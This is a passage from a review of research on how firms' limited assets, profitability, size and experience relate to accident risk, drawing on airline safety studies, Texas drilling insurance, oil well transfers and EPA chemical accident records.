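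| Firm's assets | Expected yearly saving to the firm | Does $1 million of care pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | No |
| $100 million | $500,000 | No |
| $200 million | $1 million | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |

A firm needs to be worth only $200 million, not $1 billion, for this precaution to pay off. A firm worth $10 million would also take a precaution that halved the risk if it cost less than $50,000. A shortage of assets therefore matters most when precautions are expensive.

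Limited assets also affect which firms take on a hazard. In the example, the activity costs society at least $6 million a year ($1 million for care and $5 million in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it brings in more than that. The firm worth $10 million faces an expected loss of $100,000 a year if it takes no care, so it would run the activity for any income above $100,000. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. His argument depends on a firm's assets relative to the harm it could do, so even a company of this size counts as small.

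These calculations assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the $1 million precaution, taking it removes all of the firm's expected liability instead of half. The precaution then saves money for any firm worth more than $100 million, but the firm worth $10 million would still not take it.

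Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to bear.

A government can make insurance compulsory. If insurers can observe how much care a firm takes and set its premium accordingly, the firm in the example would pay $5 million a year with the precaution and $10 million without it. It would then take the precaution and stay in business only if the activity brought in more than $6 million, which is the socially desirable outcome. If insurers cannot observe care, the requirement can make firms less careful, because a fully insured firm with a fixed premium gains nothing from taking care.

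Regulators could instead demand a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude firms that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant whose expected losses are only $100,000, although a bad accident could cost several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out owners willing and able to pay the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes the same objection to both requirements. Direct safety rules work even on firms with no assets, if the regulator knows which precautions to demand. But a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms may enter.

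### Profit and accidents at 35 airlines

Airlines have reasons to be safe besides the fear of lawsuits. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all want to penalise an unsafe airline, but can do so only if they know it is unsafe. Data are therefore needed to determine whether financial pressure makes airlines less safe in practice. The best-known attempt is her study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986.

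Rose measured financial health by operating margin, the share of operating revenue left after operating expenses. Because this measures profit rather than assets, she could test the effect of financial pressure in general but could not isolate the judgment-proof problem.

She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its profit margin the year before. The delay matters because an accident is expensive and could reduce that year's profit, making low profit look like the cause of the accident. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year.

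More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average rate for 1981–86, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more. The effect on fatal accidents looked larger but was even less precise. Rose later estimated that a margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with more than 15% fewer fatal accidents and 5% fewer accidents of all kinds.

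Good managers might produce both profits and safety, in which case more money would not make a badly run airline safer. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with its own average. The estimated link between profits and safety became larger and more precise, so permanent differences in management cannot explain it. A change of management still could, by improving both.

William Evans found an almost identical effect among 105 airlines in 1970–87, although his estimate was less precise than Rose's. Earlier studies had found no such effect. Golbe, for example, found that among 11 of the largest domestic airlines in the 1960s, the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rose thinks these studies had too few accidents to detect an effect. They also covered only the largest airlines, where she found little effect.

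### Small, medium and large carriers

Rose classed 15 airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year as small, including the Alaskan and Hawaiian carriers, World and New York Air. She classed six with more than 225,000 as large, including American, Delta and United. The table shows what a 5-point higher margin implied for each group when she compared each airline with its own averages. The incident figures cover 26 airlines in 1981–86.

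| Carrier size | Change in accident rate | 95% confidence interval | Change in reported incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −14% | −23% to −5% | −21% |
| Medium | −9% | −15% to −3% | −14% |
| Large | −3% | −9% to +2% | +4% |

Profit seems to matter most for safety at small carriers and hardly at all at the largest, but the accident data are too sparse to confirm the difference. In her basic model, Rose tested whether size affected either an airline's accident rate or how that rate varied with profit. If size affected neither, chance would still produce differences as large as hers about 23% of the time. She found stronger evidence that size affected how incidents varied with profit, since chance alone would produce such differences less than 0.5% of the time.

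The incident result depends on what airlines report. If struggling airlines hide more of their incidents, that would tend to link low profits with fewer reported incidents, but Rose found the opposite at small and medium carriers. Such under-reporting would mean that the true effect is larger than her estimate. It could also help explain the odd result that large carriers reported more incidents when they were more profitable.

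Other measures of financial health fit the theory less well. If a shortage of cash were the main problem, airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) should have had fewer incidents. This held for medium carriers, but small and large carriers with more working capital reported more incidents. Rose found these results hard to interpret, and they leave it unclear why profit matters.

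Size alone had no clear effect on accidents. With margins at zero, small carriers had an estimated 6% more accidents than comparable medium ones, and large carriers about 11% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for small carriers is consistent with anything from roughly 25% fewer accidents to 50% more, so the study does not show that small airlines were as safe as medium ones. It does give some reason to think that an airline's finances matter more for safety if it is small.

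Even the small carriers Rose studied were large by industry standards, with up to about 200 departures a day. She had to leave out commuter airlines, but she expected them to be at least as sensitive to financial pressure, and anecdotal evidence suggested the same.

Savage doubts that her results describe the deregulated industry. About three-quarters of her data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have been quicker to buy the safer jets of the 1960s and 1970s. If so, the link between profit and accidents partly reflects a single change of technology. He also points out that several well-known airlines, including Eastern, Braniff and Continental, were in serious financial trouble in the early 1980s, while the industry's accident rate kept improving.

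One possible explanation is that safety declines slowly after an airline cuts spending. An airline close to bankruptcy may still have the well-trained pilots, new aircraft and stocks of parts it paid for in better years. Accidents would rise only later, and a study of accidents one year after the cuts would miss part of the effect. Rose tried longer delays but could not separate their effects with her data.

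Savage nevertheless used Rose's estimate to calculate how many extra deaths airlines' financial weakness might cause. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection made about 960,000 departures a year. He assumed that their margins were two standard deviations below average, which implies 14.8% more accidents, and calculated about 2.5 extra deaths a year. Rose's results by airline size would imply fewer deaths if large airlines made most of those departures.

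### Airlines near their profit targets

Peter Madsen found a different pattern in a 2013 study. According to a summary from his university, BYU, he examined 133 US airlines, which had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, after Rose's period. Accident risk was highest when an airline's results were very close to its profit target, which he inferred from its recent performance. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that results deviated from the target in either direction. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

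Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. A manager who is slightly short of a target can reach it by deferring some maintenance. A manager far above the target doesn't need to, and one far below would miss it even by doing so.

This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. If risk peaks near the target, more profit makes an airline riskier below the target and safer above it. A study that fits a straight line to such data will find that profit improves safety if most of its airlines are above their targets and worsens it if most are below.

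Madsen's result is hard to explain by a shortage of cash alone, which should have made the airlines furthest below their targets the most dangerous. It is less of a problem for the theory that firms gamble when they are near bankruptcy, because an airline can fall far short of an ambitious target and remain solvent, or meet a modest one and still be close to failure. Regulators may also watch an airline more closely after a very bad year, which would make its safety record better than its finances alone would suggest.

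### Airlines in other countries

More recent studies have used data from many countries to test whether profitable airlines are safer. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009. More profitable airlines had fewer accidents, as did airlines that spent more on maintaining their aircraft. Liquidity and debt also seemed to matter, but only in some models.

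In *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024) found the same link between profit and safety among 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Thomas Walker worked on both studies and their periods overlap, so they are not fully independent.

A later paper by members of the same group, *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), gives more reason for caution. Its first model used financial measures and controls for each airline's country. In that model, a net profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 7% fewer accidents, close to Rose's 5%, although the two measures of profit differ. When information on directors and chief executives was added, the estimated effect shrank by about 90% and was no longer statistically significant.

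Well-run companies may be both more profitable and safer, in which case profit was partly a proxy for good management. But the sample also changed. The group had board information for only 107 of its 701 airlines, and the number of yearly observations fell from 2,350 to 489. Airlines with published information about their directors are probably larger than the rest, and Rose had found the weakest effect at large airlines. The results do not show how much of the drop in profit's estimated effect came from adding the board information and how much from the change in sample.

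The evidence for maintenance spending was stronger. Airlines that spent a larger share of their revenue on maintenance had fewer accidents in both models, which supports the idea that money affects safety through how airlines spend it. However, the link depends on statistical adjustment, because the unadjusted average share was 11.7% both in years with an accident and in years without one.

These international data provide little evidence about firm size because the group had no count of each airline's flights and used revenue as a substitute. Airlines with higher revenue had more accidents, as one would expect if they flew more, but this does not show whether they had more accidents per flight.

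The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an airline that cuts spending on safety, such as maintenance, may look more profitable now and become less safe later. According to Khadivar and colleagues, Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal suggested in 2004 that this might explain some of the conflicting results. Financial pressure may also affect safety through employees. *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, by Stamolampros, found that accidents and incidents at US airlines were associated with general economic conditions such as fuel prices and stock market volatility, and considered effects on staff as well as managers' decisions.

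### Insurance for Texas drillers

The airline studies compare firms with more and less money, but they do not examine a change in what a firm would have to pay after an accident. A 2001 Texas law made such a change by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance, usually a bond, for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected drillers' behaviour.

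If small drillers had been taking risks they could not have paid for, the law should have changed their behaviour much more than large drillers'. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers' violations of the state's water protection rules fell noticeably after the law, while large drillers' hardly changed. A general tightening of inspections or a change in oil prices would probably have affected both groups.

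Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from firms leaving. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's past record, and the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its social cost may have exceeded its benefit. Shavell predicted that compulsory insurance would have this effect if insurers could judge how careful a firm is.

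The result also helps distinguish the effect of limited liability from that of a shortage of cash. Premiums left small drillers with less money to spend on safety, so if lack of cash had been their main problem, the firms that stayed should have done worse. Violations fell overall, which suggests that limited liability was at least part of the problem. Boomhower's study is stronger evidence on this point than any of the airline studies, but it concerns pollution and rule-breaking, not deadly accidents. Insurers can also price the risk from a well more easily than the risk of a rare disaster.

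### Moving hazards to small firms

Liability can also change which firms do dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as toxic exposure at work, where disease may appear many years later and lead to very large claims. A big company can protect itself from such claims by leaving the dangerous task to a small separate firm. By the time workers fall ill, the small firm may have closed or have too little money to compensate them.

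Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether large companies avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms. They used data on small firms entering US industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts were making companies liable for more of the harm they caused. They linked the changes in liability to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and took this as a sign that large companies were shedding dangerous work. But an increase in small firms in a hazardous industry doesn't prove that companies are avoiding liability. New firms can enter after liability increases even if every firm can pay its claims, because higher costs change prices and how much existing firms produce.

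*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases under different US state laws, gives only partial support. It finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe once the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influences which laws states adopt. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

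Oil and gas wells offer a more direct test, because researchers can follow each well from one owner to the next. An owner must eventually seal, or plug, a well to keep it from leaking methane and contaminating groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. At $100,000 each, plugging 100 old wells would cost $10 million. A large company would have to pay all of it, but a buyer with only $2 million would go bankrupt after paying that much. The seller and buyer can therefore together gain up to $8 million at the expense of whoever has to deal with the wells later.

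*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found transfers of oil and gas wells that fit this incentive. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. The data cover California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Small firms may also run old wells more cheaply, so avoiding liability may not be the only reason for the sales. But a comparison of large and small owners would attribute an unplugged well to the small firm that bought it, even if a large company had sold it to avoid the cost of plugging.

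## New airlines and operating experience

A new airline may be less safe than an old one even if it is well funded. Even if its pilots and mechanics are experienced, they have not worked together before, and the firm has had little time to find the faults in its procedures. After deregulation, several researchers tested whether new airlines had worse safety records than established ones, and their results depended on which events they counted.

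### Accidents and deaths among the first entrants

Studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found few safety problems among the new entrants. Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines in 1982–85. Savage reports that they looked at accidents, near-collisions in the air, inspection results and maintenance spending, and could not show that the entrants were less safe. There was weak evidence that entrants spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near-collisions, but Rose, who reviewed these studies in 1991, cautions that they may simply have reported fewer. Accident rates also varied enormously among the 25 entrants, which makes it hard to detect a difference between them and the established airlines.

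Evans (1989), whose data had also linked profit to safety, found that entrants were safer. His model had one term for entrants, estimated at about −1.3, and another for established airlines after 1978, estimated at about −0.5. In a model of this kind, the ratio of the two accident rates is the exponential of the difference between the terms:

exp(−1.3 + 0.5) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

Rose puts the ratio at 44%, presumably from less rounded estimates. Other things equal, entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines. The result held whether Evans counted as entrants only completely new airlines or also those that had previously flown charters or served a single state.

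Studies of deaths found the opposite. Barnett and Higgins (1989) estimated that a passenger on an established airline in 1979–86 had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of being killed on a domestic jet flight. On the 19 entrants they studied, the chance was 1 in 870,000, almost 14 times as high. The risk for all US domestic jet flights was 1 in 7.4 million, which implies that entrants made about 5% of the flights but accounted for about 40% of the risk. Yet only three of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths on domestic flights, each in a single accident.

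Oster and Zorn found both patterns in one set of data. They compared the trunk and local service airlines with all other jet airlines that had begun scheduled interstate service. Their rates imply that these entrants made about 3.3 million departures in seven years, and the accident numbers in the last column are based on that estimate.

| Accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | Trunk and local service airlines | Entrants | Number at entrants |
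|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2.42 | 3.31 | 11 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.22 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Caused by pilot error | 0.21 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Caused by air traffic control | 0.11 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Caused by equipment failure | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1 |

The new airlines had a higher overall accident rate than the established airlines, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their fatal accident rate was four times that of the established airlines.

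### Three crashes

The entrants' fatal accident rate is based on three crashes. At the established airlines' rate, the expected number would have been 0.7, and the probability of three or more would have been about 4%. This is some evidence of higher risk, but the fatal accident rate was the only one of five overall safety measures on which Oster and Zorn found the entrants clearly worse than the trunks. The more measures researchers compare, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large difference by chance.

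The result also depends on who counts as an entrant. In *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, Oster (2012) identifies the three airlines that crashed as World, Midwest Express and Air Florida. He divides the entrants into two groups. Former charter and intrastate airlines, including World, had 0.50 fatal accidents per million departures in 1979–85. Completely new airlines had 1.49, almost seven times the established airlines' rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes, and one fewer would have halved it. Oster concludes that the numbers are too small for a confident assessment but rule out a large effect on the safety of the industry.

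World Airways' crash is poor evidence that inexperience is dangerous. Oster and Zorn point out that the airline's charter flights had given it considerable experience with the DC-10, the type of aircraft that crashed. Other classifications of airlines as new or established are just as debatable. Savage notes that Kanafani and Keeler counted Braniff and Continental as entrants because both had restarted after bankruptcy. They also counted Southwest as an entrant and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had previously flown within a single state.

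Even with similar definitions, the gap between new and established airlines depends on the measure. Oster gives the completely new airlines 1.12 passenger deaths per million boardings, or 1 in 890,000, almost the same risk as Barnett and Higgins found. But his figure for established airlines is 0.30 per million, or 1 in 3.3 million, so the ratio is less than four instead of 14. One possible reason is that established airlines flew more of the largest jets. The crash of a large, full jet adds many deaths to a rate per boarding but counts as only one flight in a rate per flight.

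### Experience in an emergency

Both studies could be right if entrants had accidents about as often as other airlines but their accidents were more likely to be fatal. In Oster and Zorn's data, 3 of the entrants' 11 accidents (27%) killed passengers, compared with 9% of the established airlines' accidents. An experienced crew may have as many engine failures as a new one but land safely after more of them. The difference could also be due to chance. If each accident had a 9% probability of being fatal, 11 accidents would include at least three fatal ones about 7% of the time.

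Many accidents have little to do with an airline's experience. In more than a quarter of the accidents at established airlines, passengers were hurt in turbulence because they had ignored the seatbelt sign. Including these accidents in the count could hide a difference in how well airlines handle emergencies.

The causes of the accidents give this explanation only weak support. Rose suggests that the entrants' higher rate of pilot error might mean their pilots had less experience or worse training. Savage attributes Air Florida's 1982 crash in Washington partly to poor certification of its pilots. But the entrants had an equally high rate of accidents caused by air traffic control, which an airline's own inexperience does not easily explain. Each rate is based on two accidents.

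### Fewer inspectors for more airlines

Evans offered a different explanation for the entrants' good record, that the FAA might have watched newly certified airlines more closely than others. But it had few inspectors to spare. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, according to figures cited by Savage. GAO's 1987 report *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983 and gave priority to certifying new airlines. The FAA later admitted that it had not done most routine inspections in those years. It began to reverse the trend in 1984 with major audits of the industry, which led to large fines for several well-known airlines.

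This history supports part of Evans's argument. New airlines had to satisfy inspectors before they could fly, while established airlines received less attention than before. But an inspector who certified a new airline might not return for a long time, so certification cannot fully explain a lower accident rate over several years. Savage thinks supervision was clearly inadequate between 1978 and 1984, yet he found nothing unusual in the industry's accident record for that period. He doubts anyone will ever know how close the country came to more accidents.

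### Rose's estimates of the value of experience

Comparing new airlines with established ones treats every new airline as equally inexperienced. In her 1990 study of profit and accidents, Rose instead measured each airline's experience by the total miles it had flown. The table shows what her estimates imply for an airline with more experience than an otherwise similar one.

| | Change per extra billion miles | 95% confidence interval | Change per extra 2.5 billion miles |
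|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | −4% | −11% to +3% | −10% |
| Fatal accidents | −22% | −38% to −1% | −46% |
| Reported incidents | −32% | −35% to −30% | −63% |

The estimate for all accidents is consistent with no effect, and it shrank almost to zero when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The estimate for fatal accidents is large but imprecise. Rose considers these results broadly consistent with the entrant studies, which found a difference in fatal accidents but not in accidents overall.

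These results fit less well with the idea that experience helps most in emergencies. If that were the whole explanation, experienced airlines should have fewer fatal accidents but about as many incidents, most of which are minor. Instead, Rose found that experience had the strongest effect on incidents. That estimate covers only 1981–86 and compares each airline with its own average. The largest airlines added the most miles in those six years, so the estimate may partly reflect incident reports falling faster at large airlines for reasons other than experience.

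Rose's figures are also of little use for judging an airline's first few years. Her model assumes that each extra billion miles has the same percentage effect. Savage's 14 entrants of the 1990s averaged about 10,000 departures a year each. At about 600 miles per flight, the average in Rose's incident data, an airline of that size would fly around 6 million miles a year and take about 160 years to reach a billion. Her model would therefore predict almost no improvement in its first five years.

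Learning is usually fastest at the start. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reviews research on manufacturing in which costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each time a firm doubles its total output to date. A new airline could double its experience several times in its first few years, while an old one might need decades to do so once. If safety followed the same pattern, new airlines would begin with a much higher risk but improve quickly.

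### Airlines founded in the 1990s

Another wave of airlines began flying in the early 1990s, and simple comparisons were less favourable to them than to the earlier wave. Savage calculated rates of three kinds of event for 1991–95. One was pilot deviations, in which a pilot departs from a rule or an instruction, for example by flying at the wrong altitude.

| Events per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | Near-collisions in the air | Pilot deviations |
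|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| Commuters under Part 121 | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| New entrant jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |

The entrants had 50% more accidents and incidents per departure than the established jet airlines, but 40% fewer pilot deviations. Savage warns that the entrants' near-collisions may be due to where they flew, and that an airline involved in one is not necessarily to blame. He did not adjust for routes or aircraft, and says only that a more careful study would probably find the entrants less safe.

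The established group in his table included Southwest and America West, which had both been entrants in the 1980s. Many weaker airlines of their generation, such as Air Florida and People Express, had already disappeared. Established airlines may therefore have better records partly because badly run firms go out of business, even if the survivors learn nothing as they age.

Savage used the 50% difference to estimate how many lives the entrants' extra risk might cost. Part 121 airlines had 17.7 deaths per million departures in 1992–96, and the entrants made 145,000 departures a year:

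0.145 × 17.7 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 extra deaths a year

This assumes that incidents are a good guide to deaths. If they are, the entrants would have about 3.8 deaths a year in total, so a crash that killed 110 people should happen about once every 29 years. ValuJet, one of the 14 entrants, had a crash of that size in May 1996. A single crash cannot disprove the estimate, but it shows that deaths in any particular year can be far from an average of 1.3 a year.

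### The first five years

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared new airlines, defined as those in their first five years, with older ones in 1990–94. It separated large airlines, which flew aircraft with more than 30 seats, from commuters.

| 1990–94 | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuters | Established commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
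| Incidents per 100,000 departures | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| FAA enforcement actions per 100,000 departures | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Departures per FAA inspection | 20 | 66 | 113 | 108 |

New large airlines had 4.5 times the accident rate of established ones. GAO's figures imply that the new airlines had four accidents in about 296,000 departures, compared with 0.9 expected at the established airlines' rate. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, the probability of four or more accidents would be about 1%, so this is stronger evidence than the three crashes of 1979–85. New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones.

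The new airlines' accidents were again more likely to be fatal. Five of their 13 killed someone, compared with 40 of the other 188 that GAO counted. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight, so the difference adds only a little support to the pattern from the 1980s.

The FAA took eight times as many enforcement actions, such as warning letters and fines, per departure against new large airlines as against established ones. That ratio exaggerates the difference between them, because the FAA also inspected the new airlines three times as often and so had more chances to find violations. Per inspection, the new airlines had about 2.6 times as many actions against them. This correction is rough, because some cases start with a report from an air traffic controller or an airline employee rather than an inspection.

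The inspection figures also weaken Evans's explanation, at least for the 1990s. The FAA inspected new large airlines more often than established ones, but the new airlines still had more accidents. The FAA might have prevented more accidents by choosing more carefully which airlines to inspect. GAO found no clear link between how often the FAA inspected an airline and how many incidents or violations that airline had.

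About half of the new airlines had no incidents in the five years, though many of these had made too few flights for one to be expected. Ten airlines accounted for 74% of the enforcement actions against new large airlines.

### Growth after the first year

GAO found that incident rates at new airlines rose after the first year, which suggests that inexperience was not the main problem. New commuter airlines began with about the same rate as established ones, but by their third year they had 11.6 incidents per 100,000 departures, twice the established rate. Their rate then fell. At new large airlines, the rate more than tripled between the first and second years, to 12.5, and was also high in the fourth and fifth.

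FAA officials suggested that new airlines were buying aircraft faster than they could train staff and organise maintenance. An airline with two aircraft can rely on a few experienced people who know everything going on, but one with 40 needs formal procedures and many more supervisors. Oster adds that when an airline grows quickly, its pilots become captains with less experience. An airline could therefore become more dangerous for a time even as its total experience increased.

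Other explanations are possible. The FAA had examined these airlines closely just before they began flying, and the effect of that scrutiny may have worn off. Some may have run short of money after their first year. GAO's yearly figures also come from few airlines. Only seven of the 18 large airlines in their second year had any incidents.

### ValuJet

FAA oversight of ValuJet did not keep up with the airline's growth. ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Through 1994, its incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, but GAO found that the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the others, which was roughly how often it inspected an established airline.

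The FAA knew about many of ValuJet's problems. In October 1994 inspectors found 35 violations, including more than 140 flights by an aircraft with a leaking hydraulic line. ValuJet paid a fine of $8,500 for the two most serious violations, which were those flights and flying with broken cargo door locks. A second detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. The airline had no programme for checking whether its maintenance was working, although the rules required one.

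In February 1996 the FAA began a special review of ValuJet, and its preliminary report of 6 May listed 130 findings about training, crew qualifications, procedures and maintenance. Five days later, a fire broke out on ValuJet flight 592, and the DC-9 crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The airline agreed in June to stop flying. The FAA said that the airline had maintenance deficiencies throughout its system, lacked engineering capability and could not show that its aircraft were fit to fly. ValuJet resumed limited service on 30 September with a much smaller fleet.

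ValuJet's use of contractors was part of the problem. The FAA acknowledged in its review that an airline can lose control of major functions, such as maintenance, when it contracts them out. Outsourcing lets a new airline expand without first building workshops and hiring mechanics, but the airline still needs enough skilled people to check the contractors' work. This supervision may be especially difficult for an airline that has never done its own maintenance.

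The FAA's national guidelines had set the same minimum inspections for new and established airlines and left local offices to decide whether to do more. In September 1996, an FAA safety review recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years. GAO's incident figures support the choice of five years, because an airline that looked safe in its first year could have twice as many incidents in its second or third.

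### Low-cost airlines in 2000–04

Some younger competitors of the old airlines had better safety results in the next decade. In *Safety Performance Comparisons in Scheduled U.S. Carrier Operations*, Flouris and Reyes compared 13 US airlines in 2000–04. The four low-cost airlines together had 2.38 accidents per million departures, against 3.91 at four regional airlines and 4.98 at the five largest traditional ones. The low-cost airlines also had less than half as many incidents per departure as the traditional airlines.

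Flouris and Reyes suggest that low-cost airlines benefit from newer aircraft and simpler organisations. Many also fly a single type of aircraft, so their pilots do not have to retrain to move between types. These advantages could outweigh a new airline's shorter history, since an older airline may still be flying jets it bought decades earlier.

The evidence for this is weak. Accident rates varied widely among the four low-cost airlines, at 0, 1.65, 6.91 and 13.02 per million departures. None of the five traditional airlines had a rate above 6.91. The low-cost group's average was low because the two airlines with the lowest rates made most of its flights. Flouris and Reyes regard only those two as true low-cost airlines, and two firms are too few to test a business model. Low-cost airlines are also not necessarily new, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

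### Learning from different kinds of failure

Haunschild and Sullivan examined age and size together in a study of 310 US airlines and their 1,346 accidents and incidents in 1983–97. The largest airlines had 1.18 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 for medium regionals, the smallest class. The regional figure is rough because Haunschild and Sullivan substituted a random value from the range for similar airlines when they didn't know a very small airline's departures.

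Airline size had no clear effect once Haunschild and Sullivan allowed for age, profit, past events and other factors. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures. At that rate, ten years would mean two fewer events, compared with an average of about four. Small airlines might therefore have worse records partly because they are younger. However, older airlines tend to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and the link with age disappeared when Haunschild and Sullivan ran the same kind of model on two halves of their sample.

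Their main question was what kind of experience helps an airline improve. They sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories, such as pilot error and mechanical failure, and measured how varied an airline's recent causes had been:

H = −Σ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. If every cause falls in one category, H is 0. If the causes are split equally among four categories, H is 1.39. They gave more weight to recent years and ignored events more than three years old.

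Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety (H), measured across all of an airline's recent events, was associated with 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures the following year. Pilot errors also became less common. Repeated failures of the same kind generally did not help airlines improve, except in accidents with only one cause.

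An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at his company. In the first, a pilot took off without having the ice removed from the aircraft. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on both engines of an aircraft, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The airline looked for a common cause and found that pressure to leave on time had led both the pilot and the mechanics to rush, although the accidents had seemed unrelated and it could have blamed each on the people involved.

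Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Airlines whose events had more varied causes had usually had more events, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody learns anything. Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the number of recent events, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

Airlines with few types of aircraft, which Haunschild and Sullivan call specialists, improved more after varied failures. Generalists, which have more mixed fleets, did not improve more after varied failures of their own. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, but specialists' rates did not. Generalists may have had departments that studied other airlines' accidents, or the FAA may have pressed them harder to act on the lessons.

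A new airline could be at a disadvantage because it is likely to start with one or two types of aircraft and, like other specialists, may learn little from accidents elsewhere. It also has few lessons to draw from its own record until it has an accident or incident. The study provides only indirect evidence about such airlines, because the variety of causes cannot be measured at an airline with no accidents or incidents in the previous three years. The main analysis therefore left out 929 of the 2,710 yearly observations.

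## Size and stored hazard at chemical facilities

Many of the airline studies left out the smallest firms, but US chemical records include both small and large sites. About 15,000 sites, from farm suppliers with a few staff to plants with thousands, reported their accidents to the EPA under the same rules.

### Accidents at 15,000 sites

The 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in India prompted the law behind these records, according to *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003). The law covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable chemicals. In the first round of filing, in 1999–2000, 15,145 RMP facilities reported 1,896 accidents from the previous five years (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007, *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*). The accidents injured 1,923 workers and killed 32. No member of the public died, although one leak at Bogalusa, Louisiana,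 led to more than 4,600 medical treatments. About 23% of the reports listed no harm or damage, so some sites reported more than the rules required.

Over 92% of the sites had no accident, and 835 had one each. The remaining 338 sites, 2.2% of the total, had 56% of the accidents (1,061). Chance alone would not produce such a concentration. If every site had had the same risk, the Poisson distribution would predict about 109 sites with two or more accidents, and those sites would have had only about 12% of the accidents.

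The sites' underlying risks therefore differed widely. The type of business made a large difference, so the variation doesn't necessarily mean that a few sites were badly run. The table combines accident counts from the 2007 study with site counts from _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_ (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007), which used a slightly different version of the database.

| Type of site | Sites | Accidents in five years | Accidents per 100 sites |
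|---|---|---|---|
| Farm suppliers | 4,317 | 90 | 2.1 |
| Water supply | 1,975 | 115 | 5.8 |
| Natural gas liquids extraction | 478 | 36 | 7.5 |
| Sewage treatment | 1,410 | 109 | 7.7 |
| Refrigerated warehouses | 563 | 52 | 9.2 |
| All sites | 15,145 | 1,896 | 12.5 |

These five types of site were the most common, making up 57% of all sites, but they had only 21% of the accidents. Oil refineries had 176 accidents, almost twice as many as all farm suppliers.

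### Employees and stored hazard

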